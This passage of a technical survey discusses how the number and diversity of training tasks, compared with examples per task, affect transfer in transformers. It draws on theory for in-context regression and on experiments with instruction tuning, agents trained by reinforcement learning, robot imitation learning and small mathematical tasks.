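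This setting is a clean test of whether tasks or examples limit transfer. A computer generates the data, so the experimenter can choose $T$ and $n$ separately and supply as many fresh examples of each task as the network can use. The new tasks can come from the same environment as the training tasks, and the best possible predictions on both sets of tasks have known formulas. In ordinary text, by contrast, nobody knows how many tasks there are or where one ends and the next begins.

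### Unlimited data from a few hundred tasks

For the training tasks, Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt{nT}$. The difficulty is that the predictions within a prompt are not independent. The network predicts the second output from the first example, the third from the first two, and so on, so one unusual example can affect every later prediction. The proof assumes that replacing one of $j$ examples changes the expected loss of the next prediction by at most $\kappa/j$, for some constant $\kappa$. Over a whole prompt, these changes add up to no more than about $1+\kappa\ln m$, which is small next to the $m$ predictions. For a network with $W$ weights, the excess risk on the training tasks is then at most of order

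$$(1+\kappa\ln m)\sqrt{\frac{W}{nT}},$$

up to other logarithms.

Li and colleagues prove that transformers with small enough weights meet this assumption, but their value of $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the 12 layers used in their experiments, $\kappa$ is over a billion even if the attention matrices have a norm of one half. The bound therefore gives a rate but no useful numerical value. In tests, predictions did become more stable as prompts got longer.

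The corresponding guarantee for new tasks adds a term of order $\sqrt{W/T}$, which doesn't contain $n$. Li and colleagues argue that even unlimited prompts from each training task typically can't make up for the difference between those tasks and new ones.

The experiments used tasks in $d = 5$, 10 and 20 dimensions, without noise. The number of training tasks, $T$, was $d^2$, $2d^2$ or $5d^2$, so in 20 dimensions it was 400, 800 or 2,000. Every prompt was new, so the networks never ran out of examples. Their error was still higher on new tasks than on the training tasks, and this gap shrank as $T$ grew.

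For a given $m/d$ and $T/d^2$, the error on new tasks was almost the same in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. Going from 5 to 20 dimensions therefore takes 16 times as many tasks for the same error. The size of the network hardly affected the error, even when the number of weights varied by a factor of 64, whereas the bound's $\sqrt{W/T}$ term grows with the number of weights $W$. With 2,000 tasks and the roughly nine million weights of the main network, that term is about 69, far above the maximum loss of 1 that the theorem assumes.

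Li and colleagues find it surprising that the error depends on $d^2/T$, because a learner that knew the problem was linear would only have to estimate how the weights vary across tasks, and a number of tasks proportional to $d$ is enough for that. They suspect, but have not proved, that training favours an algorithm that depends only on the training tasks. This would explain why network size has so little effect.

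Another experiment used only 20 training tasks in five dimensions, again with unlimited prompts. The error on a new task grew with its distance from the nearest training task, even though 20 random vectors are more than enough to span five dimensions. The networks had therefore not simply learned how to do linear regression.

Examples within a task still matter for learning the general method. When Li and colleagues trained networks on only ten of the 40 positions in each prompt, the networks failed to learn linear regression, even at those ten positions. Networks trained on all 40 positions did learn it. Both versions used 6.4 million tasks, so having many tasks did not make up for training on too few positions in each one.

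### The diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced a diversity threshold, the number of training tasks at which the effect of extra data reverses. They compared transformers with two ideal predictors.

The first ideal predictor is a memoriser. It knows all $T$ training tasks and assumes that every prompt comes from one of them. Its estimate of the weights is an average of the training tasks' weights,

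$$\hat w = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,w_t, \qquad p_t \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - w_t\cdot x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The better a training task fits the prompt, the more it counts. No predictor does better on the training tasks.

The other is ridge regression, which is the best predictor when $w$ can be any vector from a normal distribution. It calculates

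$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs in the prompt. This formula doesn't refer to the training tasks at all.

A one-dimensional example shows how differently the memoriser and ridge regression treat a new task. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, the new task has a slope of 0.4, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. If the prompt contains the single example $(1, 0.4)$, the memoriser estimates a slope of 0.92 and ridge regression estimates 0.32. With ten copies of this example, ridge regression estimates 0.39, while the memoriser assigns almost all probability to a slope of 1, so the longer prompt moves its estimate further from the correct slope.

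The main experiments used eight-dimensional tasks, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. An eight-layer transformer was trained on 128 million prompts regardless of the number of tasks, or two million prompts per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed much like the memoriser, with very low error on the training tasks and high error on new ones. With more tasks, its performance moved towards that of ridge regression, and by $2^{15}$ tasks it predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression did. The memoriser was still much worse on new tasks. To match the transformer, it would need training tasks close to every possible new one.

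Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformer on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it failed in the same way as the memoriser. With 1,024, it did better than the memoriser but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, doubling or quadrupling the number of prompts from the same tasks moved the network's predictions further from ridge regression, as one might expect if extra data on a fixed set of tasks encourages memorisation. With 32,768 tasks or more, the same increase moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold was therefore between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Doubling the length of training instead of the batch size gave the same result.

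In these experiments, more examples per task hurt performance on new tasks when there were too few training tasks and helped when there were enough. An upper bound that does not depend on $n$ is consistent with both outcomes.

The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew about in proportion to the dimension $d$. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse, so a low threshold is not a sign of a better model.

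### A transformer simple enough to solve

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analyse a much simpler network, for which they can calculate the error directly instead of bounding it. Linear attention omits the normalisation step of ordinary attention and all further layers. Apart from a minor extra term, its prediction for an input $x$ is

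$$\hat y = x^\top\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_i\Big).$$

If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the average in brackets is a noisy estimate of $w$. Training only has to find the matrix $\Gamma$, which sets how much weight the prediction gives this estimate along each direction.

If there are fewer training tasks ($T$) than input dimensions ($d$), the best $\Gamma$ for the training tasks ignores the directions that none of them uses. With no noise and unlimited training prompts of unlimited length, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by $1 - T/d$ when $T$ is below $d$, and the two errors are equal when $T$ is above $d$. (Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.) This is the linear threshold at $K$ features again, with $K = d$ because tasks can use any direction.

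With shorter prompts, the transition is gradual. For tasks without noise and an unlimited number of training prompts, the formulas by Lu and colleagues give these gaps between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks:

| Training tasks | Prompts of $d$ examples | Prompts of $10d$ examples | Unlimited prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = d/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $T = d$ | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |
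| $T = 2d$ | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| $T = 4d$ | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0 |
| $T = 10d$ | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 |

With prompts of $d$ examples, the gap roughly halves each time the number of tasks doubles. According to the same formulas, it eventually falls in proportion to $d/T$ for any fixed prompt length. Lu and colleagues used some heuristic steps to derive the formulas and checked them against simulations. Short prompts make the change gradual because they give noisy estimates, which the network has to weight by how strongly the training tasks use each direction. A limited number of tasks can show that only approximately. Long prompts leave little noise, so all that matters is whether the training tasks use a direction at all.

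More training prompts don't always help in this model. Without a penalty on large weights, the error on both old and new tasks peaks when the total number of prompts is about $d^2$, the number of entries in $\Gamma$. At that point the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. The error falls again with more prompts.

Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with two layers of attention, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap depended on $T/d$ in nearly the same way in all three cases and approached zero slightly below $T = d$.

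### Does a threshold contradict a smooth rate?

A threshold in the number of training tasks is compatible with a smooth rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, partly because that rate is an upper bound for the worst environment, where the learner has to choose between near-equal representations. In linear regression with normally distributed weights, a single method, ridge regression, is best for all new tasks, so the gap can fall like $1/T$, or vanish at a certain number of tasks, without violating the bound.

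In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the error on new tasks changed gradually as the number of tasks grew, with no jump at the threshold of $2^{14}$. Below that threshold, extra prompts make the network more like the memoriser, and above it they make the network more like ridge regression. The change in error becomes steeper with more prompts. Raventós and colleagues conclude that it would become a jump with unlimited prompts per task, but no finite experiment can show this directly.

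For eight-dimensional tasks, though, the threshold is eight in the linear model and more than 16,000 in the full transformer. Eight tasks are enough to cover every direction, but a powerful network can learn all eight directions and still memorise its training tasks. Training such a network stops favouring memorisation only when there are thousands of tasks. Linear attention can't memorise in this way because its only adjustable part is one matrix, which it applies in the same way to every prompt.

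### General learning first, specialisation later

A newer model gives reason to doubt that the threshold is permanent. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) replaces regression with predicting the next word in simple documents. Each of the $T$ tasks is a topic, defined as a probability distribution over $V$ words. Each document contains $m$ words drawn independently from one topic, and the network trains on $n$ words per topic.

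There are again two ideal predictors. The general one just counts. If a word has appeared $c$ times among the first $m$ words of a document, the predictor gives it a probability of

$$\frac{c+1}{m+V}.$$

With 32 possible words, a word that has appeared 10 times in 128 words has a predicted probability of $11/160$, or about 7%. The specialised predictor has the $T$ training topics built in and uses the document to identify which one it came from. This takes only about $\ln T$ words, so the specialised predictor needs far less of the document than the general predictor if the topic is one of the $T$.

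Learning the specialised rule means estimating about $TV$ probabilities from the training data. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the best possible learner's loss exceeds the ideal by about

$$\frac{V-1}{2n}.$$

The general rule is a simple function of the word counts, with about $V^2$ numbers to learn. Neither that count nor the total amount of data needed to learn the rule depends on the number of topics. With many topics, a learner therefore has enough data for the general rule long before it has enough for the specialised one.

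One example used 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words each. As the number of training documents grew, the transformer's loss first fell on both training topics and new topics, towards the level of the general rule. With still more documents, the loss continued to fall on the training topics but rose on new ones. By the formula, the best learner comes within 0.01 of the specialised ideal after about 12 documents per topic.

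Someone who tests only on the training topics would see steady improvement and miss the loss of generality. In another experiment, with 64 words and only 32 topics, the trained network did worse on new topics than if it had given every word the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it followed the general rule on both training and new topics.

With more topics, the general phase lasts longer but still ends. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a network that is flexible enough and trained well enough must eventually learn the specialised rule, because that rule has the lowest possible loss on the training topics. In their account, the threshold is the number of topics above which the network learns the general rule first.

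This conflicts with the conclusion that more data always helps above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network four times as long to see whether it would return to memorising late in training, and the threshold did not move. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the main network saw more than 60,000 examples of each task, and each task has only eight unknown numbers. By the standard of the topic model, that is far more data than the network needs to specialise.

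Limited capacity could explain why the networks did not learn the memorising solution above the threshold. The larger network has about eight times as many weights in its main layers as the smaller one, roughly 1.6 million against 200,000, and its threshold was also about eight times as high. But widening the larger network did not raise its threshold further, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. The optimisation may also fail to find the memorising solution. Above the threshold, the networks had a higher training loss than the memoriser, so a better solution for the training tasks existed. It is still unknown whether longer training or a better optimiser would find it.

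### How many tasks other problems need

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) proves how many training tasks are enough for a classification problem. In each task, the inputs form two round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the network has to determine which cloud an input belongs to. $\mu$ differs between tasks, but it always has length $R$ and lies in the same unknown $K$-dimensional subspace.

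The network is again a form of linear attention. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training needs

$$T = \frac{dK}{R^2} \quad\text{tasks with}\quad n = \frac{d}{R^2} \quad\text{examples each.}$$

A new task then needs about $K/R^4$ examples, almost as few as if the learner already knew the subspace. Without training on other tasks, any method needs about $d/R^4$. With $d = 500$, $K = 30$ and $R = 2$, training takes 3,750 tasks with 125 examples each, and a new task takes about 2 examples instead of 31.

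Magen and Vardi describe the training requirements as independent of the input dimension. This is true if the signal-to-noise ratio, $R/\sqrt{d}$, stays the same. If $R$ is fixed instead, doubling the dimension doubles both the required number of tasks and the required number of examples per task.

When the number of tasks $T$ is below $dK/R^2$, the exponent in the error bound shrinks gradually, in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so a quarter of the required number of tasks gives half the exponent. Once each task has the required $n$ examples, adding more doesn't improve the bound. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Magen and Vardi leave the exact trade-off between tasks and examples per task as an open question. In their simulations with 20,000 training tasks, the network nearly matched a method that was given the true subspace.

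For nonlinear functions, the number of tasks needed also depends on whether the network applies its nonlinearity before or after attention. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies tasks whose output is a fixed nonlinear function of $a\cdot x$, where the direction $a$ changes from task to task. It compares two networks. A kernel learner expands each input into a large fixed set of nonlinear features and then applies linear attention. A feature learner applies attention to the original inputs and then passes the result through a learned nonlinear function.

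In these formulas, the number of tasks matters relative to the number of input dimensions for the feature learner, and relative to the number of expanded features for the kernel learner. With $d = 20$ input dimensions and features up to the second degree, there are 229 expanded features, so the same set of tasks covers much less of what the kernel learner has to learn. The kernel learner also needs longer prompts, because features of degree $k$ need about $d^k$ examples, while the feature learner needs about $d$.

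Adding training prompts on the same tasks can't eliminate either network's error, which settles at a level that depends on prompt length and on which tasks are in the training set. Gu and colleagues found that the feature learner usually reaches a low error with fewer prompts. The kernel learner can do better on the training tasks when there are few tasks and many prompts. Their calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the predictions closely matched their simulations.

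### When new tasks come from a different environment

All the guarantees for randomly drawn tasks assume that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. If they don't, drawing more training tasks may not help, because the learner only gets a more accurate picture of the training environment.

The range of the training tasks then matters more than their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear tasks whose weights came from one region of a sphere, and varied the size of that region. When the region was small, the transformers could learn new tasks only from within it, but when it was large enough, they could also learn tasks from outside it.

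Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, explain part of this using linear attention. Their training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces. They prove that the trained network works on every task in the combined span of those subspaces, including combinations that never came up in training. If some training tasks depend only on the first input and the others only on the second, the network can also handle a task that depends on both equally, but not one that depends on a third input. The error grows with the angle between the new task and the span.

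This result may not apply to larger networks trained on a limited number of tasks. The 32 training tasks in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues spanned all eight dimensions, yet the transformer failed on a task halfway between two of them. The theorem by Kwon and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply of tasks from each subspace and a network that can't memorise individual tasks. A network that can memorise them therefore needs more than a set of training tasks that covers every direction.

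Their analysis also shows that mixing several related kinds of task shortens the long plateau that networks often go through before they begin to learn in context. In the linear model, the network spends the plateau learning the directions that all the kinds share, then learns the remaining directions quickly. Bounds on the final error don't measure this gain in training speed.

Even when the training tasks cover every direction, they may use some much more than others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the solvable model to this case. The error on new tasks depends on how well the directions used by those tasks match the ones used most in training. When the match is poor, adding training tasks can increase the error.

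An example with two directions shows why. Suppose the training tasks' weights have a variance of 1.9 along one direction and 0.1 along the other, and the estimate from a prompt has a noise variance of 0.5 along each. After training on many tasks, the network keeps $1.9/2.4$, or 79%, of the estimate along the strong direction and $0.1/0.6$, or 17%, along the weak one. For a new task of length 1 along the strong direction, the expected error is 0.37. For one along the weak direction, it is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, because the network discards most of the signal along the weak direction and keeps most of the noise along the strong one. A network trained on too few tasks to rely on either direction would have a lower error on this second task.

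This measure of mismatch also predicted the errors of a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention. Its rank correlation with the error across test environments was 0.99, compared with 0.39 for a common similarity measure that ignores the effects of limited data.

The best training environment can differ from the one in which the model will be used. Letey and colleagues considered test tasks that use many directions to different degrees. When there were few training tasks, the error was lower if they came from an environment that concentrated more heavily on the strongest directions, because the network learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage shrank as the number of training tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error because the training tasks barely used some directions needed for the test tasks.

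## Evidence from language models, agents and robots

In the regression experiments, each task is a vector, so tasks are easy to count. Researchers who work with language models, agents and robots have no agreed unit. They may count datasets, written instructions, game levels, simulated websites or the kitchens where a robot was trained. All of these fit the theory, because a task can be any distribution over examples. But the guarantees for new tasks rely on the training tasks being independent draws, and training tasks that are nearly copies of each other violate that assumption.

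### What counts as a task

Counting near-copies as separate tasks can greatly inflate $T$. An experimenter with 64 image classes can make 7.6 million different tasks that each involve telling five of the classes apart. The cluster-sampling formula gives a rough correction, with families of similar tasks in place of villages. If 200 tasks come in families of ten, and two tasks from the same family have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the 200 tasks carry about as much information as 24 independent ones.

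Nobody knows $\rho$ for most real collections, so people who build benchmarks rely on simpler rules. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and a few worked examples. Several tasks can come from the same dataset, so they removed from training every task that shared a dataset with a test task. This removed about 160 of the roughly 920 remaining English tasks and left 757. The rule stops near-copies of the test tasks from making transfer look too easy, but the training tasks can still be near-copies of each other.

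Researchers who study agents, which are models that act over many steps, use "environment" for the program in which an agent acts, such as a game or a simulated shop. The theory uses the word for the distribution that supplies tasks, so an agent's environment is a task or a family of tasks in the theory's terms.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a test for whether two agent environments $E$ and $E'$ really differ. Let an agent act in each for $H$ steps, and record everything it observes, does and receives as feedback. Their measure is

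$$\sup_{\pi}\; D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\; P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big),$$

where $z_{1:H}$ is the record, $\pi$ is a way of acting and $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. If no way of acting produces different records, the two count as the same, however much their code differs. A new goal under the same rules, such as buying shoes instead of a lamp in the same shop, is a new task in their vocabulary but not a new environment.

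The test detects exact copies but is too sensitive to detect near-copies. For example, recolouring every button in a shop changes what the agent observes, so the distance can be large even though the agent needs no new skill.

Zhang and colleagues use these distinctions to argue that agents will cope with unfamiliar rules only if they train under many different sets of rules. They think adding goals or practice under the same rules mostly makes an agent better at those rules. They wrote a position paper, so support for this claim has to come from other researchers' experiments.

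### What an experiment can hold fixed

Those experiments can't change the number of tasks without changing either the total amount of data, $N$, or the number of examples per task, $n$. If $n$ stays fixed, adding tasks means more data and usually longer training, and either could explain an improvement. If $N$ stays fixed, each task gets less data, which could hide a benefit of variety. An improvement from adding tasks is therefore more convincing when $N$ is fixed, and a decline when $n$ is fixed.

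A larger set of training tasks may do better only because it happens to include one that closely resembles the test task. To rule this out, an experimenter has to train on several sets of each size, which takes a lot of compute with large models.

### More instructions or more examples of each

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks with written instructions so that it can follow instructions it has never seen. Wang and colleagues tested their models on 119 new English tasks. For each task, the model received a definition and two solved examples, so $m = 2$. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with reference answers.

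One experiment varied the number of training tasks for a model with three billion parameters. The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, up to 757 tasks. Another experiment varied the number of examples per task, and the score stopped improving at 64. Each experiment changed only one of these numbers, so neither held the total amount of data fixed.

Beyond 64 examples per task, adding more examples of the same tasks did not improve the models' performance on new ones. Anyone with more than about 48,000 examples spread over those 757 tasks would therefore have gained more from adding tasks than from adding examples of the old ones. The experiment doesn't show whether it is better to spread a smaller number of examples over more tasks or to have more examples of each task.

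More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. The three-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, while a model roughly a quarter of its size scored 48.0 after training on 757.

Transfer to new tasks still fell well short of training on those tasks. Wang and colleagues' instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 62.0 on the new tasks, while a model of the same size scored 74.3 after training on 1,000 examples of each.

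The 757 tasks are hard to compare with the $T$ in a theorem because the models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which contains an unknown number of tasks. Instruction tuning may partly have taught them to use abilities they already had, which could take far fewer tasks and examples than learning a representation from scratch.

### Programming problems in four formats

Developers now commonly follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues studied whether a fixed number of programming problems works better in one format or in several. They used four formats:

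- Induction: write a function that fits a description and some example inputs and outputs.
- Abduction: given a function and its output, find an input that produces it.
- Deduction: given a function and an input, predict the output.
- Fuzzing: given a function and a test of it, find a valid input that makes the test fail.

One set of training runs used 20,000 induction problems. Another also used 20,000 problems, but split them equally among four formats, so only 5,000 were induction problems. A different language model wrote all the problems.

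The model trained on four formats did clearly better on mathematics tests, which neither training set resembled. It was slightly less likely to solve new programming problems in a single attempt, but more likely to solve them at least once in ten attempts. The model trained only on induction got better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones, a tradeoff the four-format model avoided.

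Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the 20,000 mixed problems with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Models from two different families again did better with the mixture, both in mathematics and on programming problems when allowed ten attempts at each. The researchers plot the scores over the course of training, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its exact size. The mixture did better despite having fewer problems, but the real problems also differed from the synthetic ones in style and difficulty, so this comparison is weaker evidence about variety than the one with equal totals.

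Even with equal totals, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of formats from the effect of which formats were chosen. Deduction problems, which involve predicting what a program will output, take careful step-by-step calculation, and that may be good practice for mathematics. If so, a model trained on 20,000 deduction problems might have done as well on the mathematics tests as one trained on the mixture. Testing this would take a separate training run for each format.

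Increasing the number of contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little, and performance levelled off early with both sets. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000 gave better results than the 81,000 on most of the programming measures. Sancaktar and colleagues kept the length of training fixed when they added the synthetic problems, so the model saw each problem fewer times. Whether these results support the theory depends on what counts as a task. If each problem is a task, tripling $T$ barely helped, but if each format is a task, the larger set of contest problems only added examples to a task the model already had.

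### Agents that move between environments

The four formats all involve short programs. Agent environments can differ much more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what an agent learns in one environment carries over to another. Their five environments were an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world where the agent follows instructions. They trained language models with three and seven billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five.

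On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the other four. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

The averages combine pairs of training and test environments with very different results. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop from 29 to 47, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on the grid world lowered the shop score from 29 to 10. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list.

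Neither the total amount of data nor the amount per environment was held fixed, since the training sets ranged from 444 problems for the crafting game to 4,000 for the search engine. More problems didn't reliably lead to more transfer. Despite having the fewest problems, the crafting game gave the larger model its biggest average gain in other environments, 6.7 points, but slightly reduced the smaller model's average.

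Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. In the three environments that each agent had not seen, the average gain over the untrained model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in only one environment. The second environment added almost nothing, even though each environment kept its full training set and these agents therefore had more data in total.

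The choice of training environments mattered far more than using two instead of one. Training in the household and then the search engine produced a mean gain of 15 points in unseen environments, while training in the household and then the shop produced a mean loss of 5. Because there were only five environments, every average depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The results support one part of Zhang and colleagues' argument, that practice under one set of rules transfers poorly to others, but they don't show that adding a handful of rule sets solves the problem.

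Longer training can also reduce transfer. In preliminary experiments reported in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed number of environments scored higher in those environments as training continued, but lower in unseen ones. Small transformers trained on a limited set of topics showed the same pattern as they specialised.

### When more environments make an agent worse

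Five environments are too few to show a trend. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 puzzles and games, such as sudoku, mazes and card games, which the agent sees as images. They set 30 aside for testing and trained a four-billion-parameter model on different subsets of the rest.

They first held the total at 7,680 training samples. As they added environments, performance went up and down without improving steadily. Because this left fewer samples for each environment, they repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment. Success in new environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Success in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 and fell to 42.1% with 160.

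Unlucky sampling of tasks only affects performance on new tasks, so it does not easily explain the decline in familiar environments. The agent had as many samples per environment as before, and more data overall, yet it solved fewer of the puzzles it had trained on. The theorems assume that the learner finds the best representation for its training data, but here training seems to have got worse, perhaps because changes that improved the model in one environment harmed it in another.

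Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation with six puzzles that they could present as either images or text. They trained a separate model on each puzzle and a joint model on all six. With text, the separate models scored 70.4 on average and the joint model 69.5. With images, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2. All runs used the same total number of samples, so the joint model had fewer samples of each puzzle. That was equally true for text, so the larger decline with images must have another cause. They also found that the updates for different puzzles pointed in opposite directions more often with images.

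They then designed a method for choosing environments that fit together. A language model breaks down recordings of agents at work into abilities, such as finding the target's position. The method then adds environments one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

$$\text{new abilities covered} \;-\; \text{similarity to those already chosen} \;-\; \text{conflict with those already chosen}.$$

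Conflict is the degree to which two environments call for opposite updates. The method covered all 72 core abilities with 30 environments. The scores on the 30 test environments were:

| Training environments | Samples for each | Total samples | New single-step environments | New multi-step environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 45 | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 256 | 43,520 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
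| 30 at random | 256 | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected | 256 | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The 30 selected environments did better than all 170, even when the larger set had more than five times as much data. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. Zhu and colleagues also tested a random set of 30, spread evenly over human-defined categories. All 170 did better than this random set when each environment had 256 samples, but about the same when the two sets had equal total data. So adding environments helped here when it also added data, but it helped less than choosing a few environments well.

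These scores don't fit well with the earlier curve, where training on 60 unselected environments gave a score of 36.4%. The paper describes the same 30 test environments for both experiments, so the experiments may measure success differently, and it is safer not to compare their scores.

When Zhu and colleagues chose the 30 environments with the most varied written descriptions, the scores were 16.3 and 8.3, about the same as for the random set. Choosing by differences in program code gave 18.6 and 9.9. Two puzzles with very different descriptions can still be near-copies that exercise the same abilities, so counting descriptions is a poor way to measure $T$. The selected set also beat the random one for a model from another family, which suggests that the choice reflects the environments and not only the model used to pick them.

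### Robots in new rooms

Robot experiments have an advantage over most agent studies because their tasks can differ in simple, visible ways. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned from human demonstrations to pour water or to put a computer mouse on its pad. The paper treats each of these as a single skill and varies the locations and objects. In the theory's terms, pouring water from a particular bottle in a particular room is a task, and $T$ counts rooms and bottles.

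The researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 locations, then trained robots on subsets that varied in the number of locations and the number of demonstrations per location. They tested every robot in eight new locations. Results improved steadily with more locations. More demonstrations per location helped at first, but using all of them was hardly better than using half.

Unlike most of the studies of language models, this one compared different numbers of locations in two ways. In the main experiments, the number of demonstrations per location stayed fixed, so the total grew as locations were added. The researchers also held the total constant, and training on more locations still gave better results, even though each location supplied fewer demonstrations.

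When every location had its own object, extra demonstrations stopped helping beyond a total of about 400 for 8 locations, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per location. As in the instruction-tuning experiments, each task needed a moderate number of examples, and more added little.

Four people then spent an afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 locations for two new skills, folding towels and unplugging a charger. In eight new locations with new objects, the robots succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging a charger.

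They also tested near-copies directly by recording four different objects in each location. The extra objects helped when there were few locations, but with 16 locations, four objects in each were barely better than one, despite providing four times as many demonstrations. Adding another object in a familiar room helped much less than adding a new room with a new object.

The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of location–object pairs, $T$. For the mouse, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The robot scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so if both figures lie on the same curve, the shortfall falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. This matches the worst-case rate for new tasks, but the match may be a coincidence. The fit has only six points, human testers assigned the scores, and nobody has yet tested the prediction.

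None of this shows that a robot trained on many skills will learn a new one. The researchers estimate that testing this would require data from thousands of skills. The MESA experiment added hundreds of robot tasks, but the gains were inconsistent.

### Small Mathematical Worlds

All the language models and agents above started from networks with extensive earlier training, as did the image-processing part of the robots' networks. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training small transformers from scratch on mathematical tasks that a computer can generate without limit. One collection of tasks uses whole numbers, in tasks such as addition, finding remainders and counting digits. The other uses permutations (reorderings of a list), in tasks such as counting the items that stay in place.

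Each network trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and received 1.28 million training examples in total, counting repeats. The number of examples per task therefore fell from 1.28 million with one task to 80,000 with 16.

Meng and colleagues froze the networks and fitted a linear predictor to their internal features to test what they had learned about other tasks. They scored the predictor by $R^2$, the share of variation in the correct answers that it explains. For whole numbers, $R^2$ on tasks outside the training set rose from 0.200 after training on one task to 0.371 after training on 16. More data can't explain the improvement, because each task received less data as the number of tasks grew.

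For permutations, $R^2$ rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight and was 0.301 with 16. An untrained, randomly initialized network reached 0.215, so training on a single task did not help with other tasks. A simpler network without attention showed no such trend for whole numbers.

Learning a new task from a few examples was a different matter. Meng and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the whole-number networks on 20 examples of finding the predecessor, the number that comes just before a given one. A closely related task, finding the successor, was in the set of eight training tasks but not in the set of four. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

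| Training tasks | Training examples per task | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 4, without successor | 320,000 | 0.3% |
| 8, with successor | 160,000 | 72% |
| 7, the same set without successor | 183,000 | 17% |
| 16, with successor | 80,000 | 21% |
| 16, with twice as much training | 160,000 | 36% |

Removing the successor task lowered performance by 55 percentage points, even though each remaining task then had slightly more data. Most of the improvement from four tasks to eight therefore seems to come from one related task rather than from the number of tasks. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations above ten points in both conditions, but the 55-point difference is much larger.

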